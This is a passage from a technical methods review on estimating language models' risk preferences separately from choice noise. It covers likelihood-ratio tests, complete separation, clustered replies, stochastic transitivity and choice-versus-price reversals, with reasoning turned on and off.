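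The intercept is the log odds at a sure amount of zero, where every sensible chooser takes the gamble and a more precise chooser takes it more reliably. Many analysts subtract a central value from their variables before fitting. If this analyst had subtracted 10 from every sure amount, the intercepts would have been 1 and 4, and the same data would have seemed to show that reasoning made the model more willing to take a sure amount.

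Slopes can mislead in the same way. If κ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 in the portfolio task while β stays at 0.004, the coefficient on R goes from −0.0012 to −0.0024, and the model looks twice as averse to risk. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warned sociologists that the coefficients in these regressions also depend on the amount of unexplained variation, so two groups can have different coefficients even if the causes work identically in both. Analysts should compare the ratios of the slopes, because a change in noise multiplies all the slopes by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratios.

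One response is to give each group its own noise scale, as *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009) does. In a working paper on discrete choice, Davis, Burton and Kragt describe a version for groups that share preferences but differ in noise. They also repeat a warning that models which let both preferences and noise vary may still fail to separate the two. That warning arose for models in which scale and preferences vary across people in ways the analyst cannot observe, whereas with two reasoning conditions the analyst knows which condition produced each reply. The ladder also fixes the unit, because adding one token to the sure amount raises its value by exactly one token, so the slope on s measures only precision.

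### Four models for two conditions

The comparison needs two new parameters, δ for the change in preference and λ for the change in noise:

c(reasoning) = c(immediate) + δ

ln σ(reasoning) = ln σ(immediate) + λ

The noise is unchanged when λ = 0 and halved when λ = −0.69. The analyst fits four models to the pooled data, with δ, λ, both or neither fixed at zero.

Suppose, as in the case above, that the true c stays at 8 and the true σ falls from 2 to 0.5. The experimenter offers sure amounts from 2 to 10 and collects 100 replies to each amount in each condition. The table shows the four fits if the observed shares exactly match the predicted ones. The last column is twice the gain in log-likelihood over the model in which nothing changes.

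| What may change | Certainty equivalent | Noise scale | Gain in fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Only preference | 7.7, then 8.2 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Only precision | 8 | 2, then 0.5 | 174 |
| Both | 8, then 8 | 2, then 0.5 | 174 |

A likelihood-ratio test compares two models when one is a special case of the other. If the larger model has one extra parameter and that parameter is unnecessary, twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For two extra parameters, the threshold is 5.99.

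An analyst who fitted only the first two models would see a gain of 8 and wrongly conclude that reasoning had raised the certainty equivalent from 7.7 to 8.2. This is the bias of a low list again, because a model with one noise scale can explain the extra sure choices only by changing c.

The right test for a change in preference compares "both" with "only precision", because each of these models allows the noise to differ. The gain here is zero. The test for a change in precision compares "both" with "only preference", and the gain of 166 clearly shows that precision changed. The test cannot compare "only precision" with "only preference", because neither is a special case of the other. But they have the same number of parameters, so the one with the higher likelihood fits better.

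A gain near zero doesn't prove that c stayed the same, because there may be too few data to show a change. With tens of thousands of replies, a change of 0.05 tokens can pass the test and still be too small to matter. The estimates of δ and λ, with their intervals, are therefore more useful than a test result. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), which compares two ways of measuring human risk attitudes, also focuses mainly on the difference between average risk aversion in choices and in valuations, rather than on either average.

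For the portfolio task, the "only precision" model multiplies both slopes by a common factor, while the "only preference" model keeps γ₁ fixed and lets γ₂ change. Both models need a separate position term α for each condition, since reasoning can alter position bias. Any tremble rate should also be allowed to differ by condition. Otherwise the fit will increase σ to account for extra trembles, and may shift c if the list is lopsided.

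A model with this many parameters can fit one set of choices well but predict new ones badly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) guarded against this by testing their estimates on held-back choices. They studied language models in three social dilemmas, where each player's interest conflicts with the group's. Along with preferences, they estimated precision, lapses (their word for trembles), a tendency to repeat the last action, and how far ahead the language model planned. The full model predicted the held-back choices better than simpler versions did. An analyst could similarly fit the four models to choices on most of the gambles and see which one best predicts choices on the rest.

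### Splitting a change in choice share

Changes in c and σ are easy to attribute to preference or noise, but a change in choice shares is harder to divide between the two.

Suppose c rises from 8 to 9.5 and σ falls from 2 to 0.5. The probability of taking a sure 9 then falls from 0.622 to 0.269, a change of −0.353. The analyst splits this change between c and σ by changing one parameter at a time, and the split depends on which parameter changes first.

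| Order | Probability in between | Preference | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, then noise | 0.438 | −0.185 | −0.169 |
| Noise, then preference | 0.881 | −0.612 | +0.258 |
| Average of the two | | −0.398 | +0.045 |

Either order of the two changes gives a correct calculation, but the order determines whether less noise makes the model take the sure 9 more or less often. Less noise makes the model take it less often if c moves first, because the sure 9 is already the worse option when the noise falls, but more often if the noise falls first, while the sure 9 is still the better option.

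The average, which economists call the Shapley value, treats the two orders equally, and the averaged effects add up to the total change. But noise had a sizable effect in either order, and the two effects nearly cancel, so a reader who sees only the average of +0.045 could conclude that noise hardly mattered. An analyst who reports the average should also report both orders.

The split also depends on the sure amount. For a sure 12, the same changes in c and σ raise the probability from 0.881 to 0.993, and the averages are −0.055 for preference and +0.167 for noise. Preference has the larger effect at 9 and noise has the larger effect at 12, so a statement such as "most of the effect of reasoning is a change in preference" is meaningless unless it specifies the amount. Reporting that c rose by 1.5 tokens and σ fell to a quarter of its earlier value avoids this problem.

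### When answers never vary

A model that reasons may give the same answer every time it is asked a question. The model in an earlier example always took the gamble over a sure 7 and always took a sure 9 over the gamble, in 50 replies to each question. Any c between 7 and 9 can fit these data, and the fit keeps improving as σ shrinks towards zero, so the likelihood has no maximum.

Statisticians call this complete separation, which means some combination of the variables predicts every answer correctly. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) also defines a milder form, quasi-complete separation, in which the only ambiguous cases lie exactly on the dividing line. This would happen if the list included 8 and the model split its answers there but nowhere else. The estimate of c would then be 8, but the estimate of σ would still shrink to zero. According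 to *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018), Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that maximum likelihood gives an infinite estimate exactly when the data are separated.

Software does not always make this obvious. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) describes how a standard program's successive estimates grow towards infinity while the log-likelihood flattens. The program stops when further gains fall below a set threshold, so the σ it prints depends more on its stopping rule than on the chooser. A program that limits its search range may stop at the limit instead, as has happened in published work on language models.

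A noisy model can produce separated data. For example, a model that would give the other answer 2% of the time could well give fifty identical replies. Separation shows only that the likelihood keeps rising toward the edge of the parameter space, a point *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) makes in more technical terms.

Such data still limit σ. The earlier upper limit of about 0.29 assumed c = 8, and any other c between 7 and 9 would require a smaller σ, because one of the two amounts would then be closer to indifference.

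Finer steps between the sure amounts tighten the limits much more than extra replies do. With ten times as many replies at 7 and 9, the limit on σ falls only from 0.29 to 0.17, and the interval for c doesn't narrow. If the experimenter instead adds sure amounts 0.2 tokens apart and the model still switches cleanly between two neighbouring amounts, the limit on σ falls to 0.029 and the interval for c shrinks to 0.2 tokens. If the model doesn't switch cleanly, the experimenter can estimate σ rather than only bound it.

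If the model has open weights and answers immediately, the analyst can avoid the problem by reading the logits. A logit gap of 8 means that the model gives the less likely letter in about three of 10,000 replies. A normal sample would probably miss it, but the regression on logit gaps can still use the gap. This works less well when the model reasons before answering, because most of the variation may then lie between reasoning traces instead of in the final letter.

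A prior or a penalty can also keep the estimates finite. The best-known penalty, David Firth's, uses the Jeffreys prior. If only the amounts 7 and 9 are on the list, this is equivalent to adding half a reply to each of the four counts. With 50 replies at each amount, the log odds become −ln(50.5/0.5) = −4.6 at 7 and +4.6 at 9, which gives c = 8 and σ = 0.22. With 500 replies at each amount, still identical within each amount, the same penalty gives σ = 0.14, although the model has not become more precise. The penalty and the number of replies determine the estimate, so two separated conditions with different numbers of replies would seem to differ in noise.

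A prior based on other evidence, such as the noise scales of similar models, is easier to defend. The analyst should state this prior and repeat the estimation with a wider one. If the estimate of σ changes a lot, the data provide little information about σ, and it is more honest to report an upper limit.

Limits on the estimates are often enough for a comparison. If σ is 2 when the model answers at once, with an interval from 1.8 to 2.2, and below 0.29 when it reasons, then precision is higher with reasoning. If c is 8 when the model answers at once and between 7 and 9 when it reasons, there is no sign of a change in preference. If c were instead 6 ± 0.4 when the model answers at once, the interval from 7 to 9 would show that c is higher with reasoning.

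The four-model comparison can also be used under separation, because the log-likelihood approaches a finite limit even when σ has no finite estimate. The usual thresholds may be wrong, though. It is safer to simulate many data sets from the smaller model, fit both models to each, and count how often the gain in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

### Counting the evidence correctly

On a wide, evenly spaced ladder, the standard error of c is roughly

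√(σ × step/n)

where step is the distance between sure amounts and n is the number of replies to each. With steps of 1 token and 50 replies, this gives 0.2 tokens at σ = 2 and 0.1 at σ = 0.5. The standard error of the difference between those two conditions is about 0.22, so the experiment could easily miss a change in c of less than 0.4 tokens.

The formula assumes that every reply is independent, which is untrue if several answers come from one reasoning trace. Take the earlier example in which 96% of the variance lay between traces. If the experimenter draws m answers from each trace and ρ is the share of variance between traces, then N answers are worth about

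N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A hundred answers from ten traces are worth about ten, and the true standard error is about three times the one that a standard program prints. Drawing a fresh trace for every reply avoids this. If the experimenter has drawn several answers from each trace to split the variance, the analysis should treat each trace as one cluster.

Replies to the same gamble can also be correlated, even if each has its own trace. A model may value a gamble more than its fitted utility function predicts because of a round number or a familiar amount. All of its replies to that gamble then deviate in the same direction, and asking 500 more times only repeats the deviation. The likelihood that Buchanan and Foster used for sampled answers treats the 20 replies to a pair as independent given the portfolios' returns and risks. If the quadratic formula omits something about a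 pair that affects the replies, the 16,000 replies contain less evidence than the same number of independent replies would.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that draws whole gambles with replacement and refits the models each time. Each draw should keep all the replies to a gamble together, including both listing orders and both reasoning conditions, because the comparison depends on the same gambles appearing in every order and condition. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of gambles, preferably thirty or more. With a single gamble and a single ladder, there are no other gambles to draw, and the result applies only to that gamble.

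### What to report

To check or reuse the estimates, readers need the formula for the choice probability, including where the noise enters and in what unit. A reported 40% rise in precision could be measured in tokens, utility or logits, and the percentage can differ between them. The report should give c (or β) and σ for each condition with their intervals, the covariance between them, and the log-likelihoods of all four models. If it also gives the choice counts for each gamble, listing order and condition, readers can fit a different noise model.

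A study should report the temperature and top-p, because σ depends on both, and the number of traces as well as the number of answers. It should also report the number of invalid replies in each condition. Buchanan and Foster left these replies out of the likelihood and reported their frequency separately, which is reasonable when they are rare. But if 2% of immediate replies and 15% of reasoned ones are refusals to choose, the two conditions no longer cover the same decisions. The model may well have been closest to indifference in the decisions it refused, in which case leaving them out would make its choices after reasoning look more precise than they are.

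## Testing whether one preference plus noise fits

A fitting program returns a certainty equivalent and a noise scale for any set of choices, even if the chooser has no stable preference. Separating preference change from noise is therefore meaningful only if a single preference underlies the varying answers. The most lenient of several tests for this checks whether a utility function predicts choices left out of the fit.

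### Predicting new choices

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) ran this test on six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each question offered two gambles with randomly generated payoffs and probabilities. They added logistic noise to expected utility and tried most of the common utility functions, including linear, quadratic, CARA and CRRA utility and the value function of prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently. The table shows how often the best function for each model predicted its held-out choices.

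| Model | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | Instruction-tuned | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct (7B) | Instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Pre-trained only | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math (7B) | Mathematics | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Pre-trained only | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | Reasoning | 60% |

A pre-trained model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has also learned to follow requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that no utility function they tried describes the pre-trained and reasoning models well. They also warn that many earlier studies interpreted fitted parameters without first checking the fit.

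Models with similar scores on a risk questionnaire can differ widely in how well a utility function predicts their choices. In the same study, all six models scored as having average risk tolerance on a 13-item scale from personal finance. The reasoning model scored 24.9 and Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 25.6, but a utility function predicted 60% of one model's choices and 94% of the other's.

Low accuracy doesn't prove that a language model lacks a preference, though, because noise also lowers accuracy. If a chooser takes its preferred option in 60% of replies to every question, even a perfect description of its preference predicts only 60% of them. The highest possible accuracy is the probability of the more common answer to each question, averaged over all questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random choice keeps accuracy below 100%. An experimenter has to repeat each question to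 estimate this ceiling, and can then compare the fitted model's accuracy with it. Position bias could also have lowered the scores, since Wang and colleagues' choice formula has no term for it.

High accuracy can also be misleading. In an earlier example, half of a model's reasoning traces switch to the sure amount at 10 tokens and the other half at 6. At 7, 8 and 9 tokens, the model takes the sure amount half the time, but the best-fitting logistic curve predicts 31%, 50% and 69%. On a ladder from 1 to 15 tokens, this curve still predicts 86% of the replies correctly, which is the highest accuracy possible.

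Comparing the shares themselves reveals the problem. If Y of the n replies to a question take the sure amount, and the fitted probability is P, the misfit is

G = 2 Σ [Y ln(Y/(nP)) + (n − Y) ln((n − Y)/(n(1 − P)))]

where the sum runs over all questions. When the fitted model is correct, G is on average about equal to the number of questions minus the number of fitted parameters. Here that is 15 − 2 = 13, and G exceeds 22.4 only about 5% of the time. With 50 replies at each amount, and observed shares that match the true ones, G is 36. (When some expected counts are close to zero, as they are at the ends of this ladder, it is safer to find the threshold by simulating data from the fitted curve.) With enough replies, every simple formula fails this test, so the analyst should also look at how far the predicted shares are from the observed ones.

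### Changes that should not matter

A utility function can fit a model's choices on one set of prompts well even if the model would choose differently with other labels or an extra option. Buchanan and Foster tested for this with six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1. They used the same twelve models whose risk aversion they had estimated, again without reasoning.

| Diagnostic | What it requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
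|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the offered labels | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | A gradual path from a worse portfolio to a better one crosses a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
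| Reflexivity (label invariance) | Two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than A and B leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest transitivity score, 0.857. (The paper's text gives the minimum as 0.957, but its own table lists this lower score.) A model with random preferences would score about 0.5, so even 0.857 indicates a fairly consistent ranking.

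The monotonicity and transitivity scores depend only on which option has the higher probability after averaging over both listing orders, so a probability of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. A noisy chooser can therefore score as well as a precise one, which makes these scores good tests for an underlying preference in noisy choices.

Rewording the prompt didn't affect monotonicity in any of the seven open-weight models, but it changed some other scores. With one alternative wording, Gemma 2's transitivity fell from 0.986 to 0.890 and its reflexivity from 0.797 to 0.173.

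A reflexivity score near zero means that one label gets almost all the probability even though both labels describe the same portfolio. This is harmless, since the investor gets the same thing either way. To see whether this bias matters when the portfolios differ, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the open-weight models favoured the same position in both listing orders. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs with equal fitted utility.

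The scores for reflexivity and independence are harder to compare across models, because they mix the size of a violation with choice precision. If adding a third portfolio changes the log odds between A and B by Δ, the independence score is

2/(1 + e^|Δ|)

Log odds grow with precision (κ), so the same shift in value lowers the independence score more for a more precise model. Gemma 4 has the lowest score, 0.122, which corresponds to a change in log odds of about 2.7. The smaller Llama 3.1 has the highest, 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 0.16. Dividing these changes by each model's κ gives value shifts of about 1.8 percentage points of expected return for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama. The conversion is rough because it starts from average scores, but it reverses the order of the two models.

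The same problem appears in the copies of Llama that Buchanan and Foster trained to have the same β but different κ. The copies' independence scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 at κ values of 1, 2 and 4. If the third portfolio had shifted values by the same amount in all three copies, the scores would have been about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. So part of the decline comes from the formula and the rest from larger shifts in value. If reasoning makes a model more precise, its scores on these two diagnostics could fall even though its values are no less stable. Researchers should therefore report violations in units of payoff.

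Independence can fail in a random utility model whose shocks are correlated across options. Correlated shocks can't explain a failure in one-letter answers, because token sampling makes the shocks independent. If adding C changes the odds between A and B, the difference between their logits has changed, and so has the difference in the value the model assigns to them. An estimate of β from pairs of portfolios may then be wrong for a list of three.

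### A condition on the strength of preference

Ordinary transitivity concerns only which option wins more often, while strong stochastic transitivity also concerns how often it wins. Let P(A, B) be the probability of choosing A over B. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 50%, the condition is

P(A, C) ≥ max[P(A, B), P(B, C)]

For example, if a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A share of 60% would violate this condition but still satisfy ordinary transitivity.

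The condition must hold if every option has one fixed value and the noise has the same distribution in every comparison. The value gap between A and C is then the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. A larger gap cannot lower the share of choices that go to the higher-valued option.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared all pairs within four sets of 50 items. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

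The researchers first ranked the items by their average win rate. For every three items A, B and C, in ranked order, they calculated how far P(A, C) fell short of the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C), counting zero if it didn't, and averaged the results. Some shortfall would occur by chance even if the condition held. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which the probability of choosing one item over another never falls as the gap between their average win rates grows. The curve could otherwise take any shape, so the test did not depend on the noise being logistic or normal. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve, each with as many comparisons as the real data, and calculated the average shortfall in each.

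The real shortfalls were larger. Chawla and colleagues report rejecting the single-score explanation "in nearly all cases" on the pooled data. When they repeated the test with wording and order held fixed, they rejected it for all 28 combinations of model and dataset, so changes in wording or order cannot explain the result. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. It usually picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it picked the old woman over the athlete.

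The violations vary greatly in size. With wording and order fixed, the typical shortfall beyond what chance would produce was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Both violations are statistically significant, but the second is too small to matter.

The test by Chawla and colleagues covers models with one score per item and independent noise of the same size in every comparison. They say it covers any random utility model, which is too broad. Choices between gambles can violate the strong condition even when the preference is stable. In the first ladder example, the model took the gamble over a sure 9 in 60% of replies and over a sure 8 in 80%. Almost any model would take a sure 9 over a sure 8 nearly every time, so the strong condition requires the gamble to beat the sure 8 nearly every time. The observed rate falls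 about 20 points short, even though the certainty equivalent stays the same, because the model makes fewer errors when two options are easy to compare. The random preference model violates the condition for a similar reason, because its chooser never takes a dominated option.

None of the four datasets involves risk. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, whom a car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The last two questions have correct answers, so inconsistent replies reflect confusion about the facts rather than unstable preferences. To apply the test to gambles, researchers would need to leave out dominated options and simulate the data from a noise model suited to gambles, such as random preferences.

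Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent orderings and draws one for each reply, much as different reasoning traces can follow different decision rules. A mixture of orderings generally predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering. But the strong condition also failed in eight of the 28 combinations where the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ordering. Mixing can't explain those eight failures, which are perhaps due to noise that differs between comparisons.

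### Growing coherence in larger models

*Utility Engineering*, an earlier paper by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), seems to suggest the opposite. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They averaged the answers over both orders of presentation and fitted Thurstone's model, which assumes normally distributed noise. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Preference cycles also became rarer with size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of random triplets formed one. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

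These measurements don't contradict the later test. A language model's choices can have no cycles and still violate the strong condition, as in the example with shares of 70%, 80% and 60%. Mazeika and colleagues also reduced each probability to the more common choice before measuring accuracy, which removes information about the strength of the preference. Their version of Thurstone's model gives every option its own noise variance, so it can also violate the strong condition. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. Then A should beat B 63% of the time and B should beat C 92% of the time, but A should beat C only 74% of the time. The two papers also studied different language models, and the later one included no proprietary ones.

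Mazeika and colleagues interpret a good fit as evidence of one underlying utility function, whereas Chawla and colleagues argue that a single ordering hides several. When measuring risk attitudes, this disagreement matters more for σ than for the certainty equivalent c. If the relationship between value gaps and choice shares varies between pairs of options, a single σ does not describe the model's choices, even if its ranking of the options is stable.

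Mazeika and colleagues included gambles in one experiment, with options such as a 50% chance of $100. They compared the fitted utility of each gamble with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, and the difference was smaller for larger models. This supports using expected utility to describe larger models' choices. It doesn't show how risk averse those models are, because a model can pass this test whatever the curvature of its utility function.

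### Comparing choices with prices

The evidence so far comes only from choices. A stricter test is whether a model ranks gambles the same way when it prices them. People often rank them differently in the two tasks. In experiments published in the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with a high chance of a modest prize, called the P-bet, and a bet with a low chance of a larger prize, here called the D-bet. Many people chose the P-bet but put a higher price on the D-bet.

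This reversal rules out a single risk-aversion parameter, r. Suppose the P-bet is a 90% chance of 10 and the D-bet is a 30% chance of 30, so both have an expected value of 9. Under CRRA utility, anyone who chooses the P-bet has r above 0, and anyone who prices the D-bet higher has r below 0.

A preregistered experiment, published by a single author in a 2026 forum post, looked for this reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of a P-bet and a D-bet, eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other, three prompt formats, and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. For each pair, the models chose between the two gambles in one conversation and gave a selling price for each gamble in two others. The experiment collected ten replies to every question, for a total of 25,920 calls.

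Let p be the share of choices that favour the P-bet, and q the probability that a price for the P-bet is above a price for the D-bet, with ties split evenly. If one choice and one pair of prices are drawn at random, they disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term covers the human pattern of choosing the P-bet and pricing the D-bet higher, and the second covers choosing the D-bet and pricing the P-bet higher. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.35, the total is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59, or 59%.

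In the main prompt format, this inconsistency fell from 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7% at the highest, and it fell in all four models. The 48.4% figure means little on its own, because a model that answered every question by flipping a coin would score 50%.

The author therefore also calculated the least disagreement that the shares allow. In the example, 80% of choices but only 35% of price comparisons favour the P-bet. Even if choices and price comparisons were paired to agree as often as possible, 45% of the pairs would still disagree. In general, this minimum is the gap between p and q. It averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest.

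If choices and prices were random draws from the same probabilities, p and q would be equal and the minimum would be zero, apart from sampling error. With only ten replies per question, sampling error alone could produce an average gap of up to about 18 percentage points. Both figures are well above that, so choices and prices follow different probabilities. The direction of the inconsistency also supports this. At the lowest settings, the human pattern made up 38.9 points of the inconsistency and the opposite pattern 9.5, whereas coin flips would produce the two equally often.

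However, a model could have the same preference in both tasks even if its probabilities differ. Suppose that in every pair it chose the P-bet 82% of the time and priced it higher 52% of the time. The two patterns would then make up 39.4 and 9.4 points, very close to the reported averages, and the minimum would be 30%. But the model would favour the P-bet more than half the time in both tasks, so it could have one ranking and be noisier when it sets prices. The clearest evidence of a real reversal would be individual pairs where p is well above one half and q is well below it. Averages cannot show how many such pairs there are.

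The results also suggest that more reasoning mainly made the answers less variable. Of the 17.7-point total drop in inconsistency, 10.6 points came from the inconsistency beyond the minimum, which fell from 14.2 to 3.6 points. This part disappears when either the choices or the price rankings stop varying. The other 7.1 points came from the minimum, and part of that drop may also reflect less variable answers, because less variability means less sampling error.

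The author calls the paper a work in progress and asks readers to criticize the method, so these results need replication. The effect of reasoning is also hard to isolate, because visible replies were about ten times longer on average at the highest reasoning settings, and providers may change other things along with the setting. Still, the design is easy to repeat, and inconsistency was low when one gamble dominated the other, so the models were not simply failing to compare the gambles.

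### What to conclude from a failed test

If the fitted shares differ from the observed ones, this limits which choices c and σ can predict. The pattern of differences often suggests a better model. For example, a flat stretch in the middle of the choice curve suggests two decision rules. If no reasonable model fits, the analyst should report the choice shares for each gamble without r, which would not predict choices between other gambles.

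Failures of label invariance are the easiest to handle, because showing the options in both orders usually keeps c meaningful. If independence fails, the estimates apply only to lists with the same number of options. A failure of strong stochastic transitivity is a reason to try random preferences, or noise that depends on how hard two options are to compare, before concluding that the language model has no stable preference. If choices and prices disagree, a certainty equivalent estimated from choices should not be used to predict the prices a language model will set.

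Researchers comparing reasoning conditions should run the tests separately in each one. A model might fail the tests when it answers immediately but pass them after reasoning. The difference in c between the conditions would then not measure a change in preference, because the c from immediate answers is only the midpoint of a curve. A more accurate report would say that the model's choices fit a single preference only after reasoning, and would give c for that condition alone.

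If only the reasoning condition fails the test, reasoning may have introduced a second decision rule. But less noisy choices also make small violations easier to detect, so a model could fail after reasoning because of a flaw that noise had previously hidden. Comparing the size of the violations in units of payoff, with uncertainty intervals, is a better guide than comparing which condition passed.

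## What reasoning does to measured risk attitudes

Language models that reason before answering usually choose more consistently and closer to expected value than models that answer immediately. Few experiments measure both preference and noise in the same model with reasoning off and on, so it is harder to tell whether reasoning changes the model's preference or only reduces noise.

### Thinking on and off in the same model

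Tak and colleagues compared models from several families with built-in reasoning, which they call thinking, switched on and off. They first tested whether the models' decisions satisfied four axioms of rational choice: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. With thinking on, a larger share of decisions satisfied the axioms in every family and at every model size.

They then had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, choose between a sure amount S and a gamble that pays G with probability p. Their choice rule was

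P(gamble) = Λ(τ[w(p)G^ρ − S^ρ] + b)

Here τ is choice precision and b is a general leaning towards the gamble. The exponent ρ equals 1 − r, so ρ = 1 means risk neutrality, and w(p) is the weight the model gives to a stated probability p. With thinking on, Qwen3 switched abruptly from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal. The fitted ρ was close to 1, and w(p) was close to p.

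Tak and colleagues fitted a utility function only to thinking models, so there is no matching estimate with thinking off. They considered it ungrounded to fit one to models that often fail the axioms. But noise alone can make a model with a stable preference fail the axioms.

If the choice curve is nearly flat when the model answers without thinking, ρ can hardly be estimated. It appears only inside the brackets, which τ multiplies, so as τ approaches zero every value of ρ predicts the same share of gambles. Suppose a model has a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens on the ladder from 5 to 15, and an experimenter collects 50 replies to each amount. With a noise scale of 0.5 tokens, the standard error of the certainty equivalent is about 0.1. With a noise scale of 20, the model takes a sure 5 in 46% of replies and a sure 15 in 59%. The standard error is then about 2, and the fitted slope is less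 than two standard errors from zero, so the data put no lower or upper limit on the certainty equivalent at the 95% level. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 55,000 replies. Under these conditions, a report that ρ moved "from 0.6 to 1" would be comparing the 1 with a starting value that the data barely constrain.

A curve can also look flat because of the chooser's preference. In their first fit, Tak and colleagues fixed ρ at 1 and w(p) at p, and let only τ and b vary. A chooser with no noise that values an even chance of G at 0.4G switches when the gamble's expected value exceeds the sure amount by 0.1G, which is 1 when the prize is 10 and 10 when the prize is 100. When its choices are pooled across prizes, the share of gambles chosen rises gradually as the difference in expected value goes from 1 to 10, and the fit gives low precision. Qwen3's abrupt switch at zero can't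 be confused in this way, because a switch like that requires both a nearly neutral preference and little variation across prompts.

The estimates of ρ and w(p) are less independent than they appear. Tak and colleagues used Prelec's weighting function, w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α], where α and β set its shape. For a gamble on G or nothing, the certainty equivalent is then

c = G · exp[−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α]

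Certainty equivalents depend on β and ρ only through the ratio β/ρ, so a chooser with both equal to 1 has the same certainty equivalents as one with both equal to 0.5. Certainty equivalents near pG therefore show that Qwen3 was nearly risk neutral in these choices, but they don't show that its utility was linear or its probability weighting undistorted.

The same experiments also deliberately changed the model's preferences for comparison. When prompted to feel fear, the thinking model almost never gambled at any of the amounts offered, and when prompted to feel anger, it gambled even where gambling had the lower expected value. Tak and colleagues describe these prompts as weakening the model's sensitivity to expected value. However, the share of gambles would also stay near zero, with no change in noise, if the model's certainty equivalent fell below every sure amount offered. Adding an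 emotion directly to the model's internal activations had milder effects. The share of gambles still rose with expected value but shifted in the direction seen in people, which is much easier to identify as a change in preference.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared different models instead of different settings. They started from three pairs of gambles and varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, the explanation they requested, and whether they stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each of the 20 language models answered every version ten times at a temperature of 1. A sample of 360 Americans chose among the same gambles.

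The frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much like an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Across the versions, their choice shares correlated with that agent's choices at 0.86 to 1, compared with below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. No frontier model closely resembled people; the nearest was Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.42. The three pairs resemble classic problems on which people depart from expected utility, so the human correlation probably overstates how far people are from maximizing expected payoff in general.

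A correlation is a poor measure of the size of the noise. If a model chose the option with the higher expected payoff in exactly 60% of replies to every version, its correlation with the maximizing agent would be 1, apart from sampling error. Ge and colleagues therefore also measured decisiveness, the average share of replies that gave the more common answer. It was high for all the language models and somewhat higher for those that reason. So the conversational models answered each version fairly consistently, but their answers changed with the order, the framing and the requested explanation. As in Foster's matching game, pooling the versions would make these changes look like noise.

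The consistency scores need care for a related reason. If p is the share of replies that choose a given option, the framing score is 1 minus the average of

|p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

This formula makes sense if the loss version turns each gain into an equal loss, so that a maximizer reverses its choice. But a chooser that avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, the classic human pattern, also reverses its choice and scores 1, so a high score is not evidence of risk neutrality. A coin flipper would score about 0.82 on both framing and order, because sampling error with ten replies per version would lower the scores from 1. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people were much closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones on both scores. This may be partly because people disagree with one another, which puts their pooled choice shares near 50% in every version.

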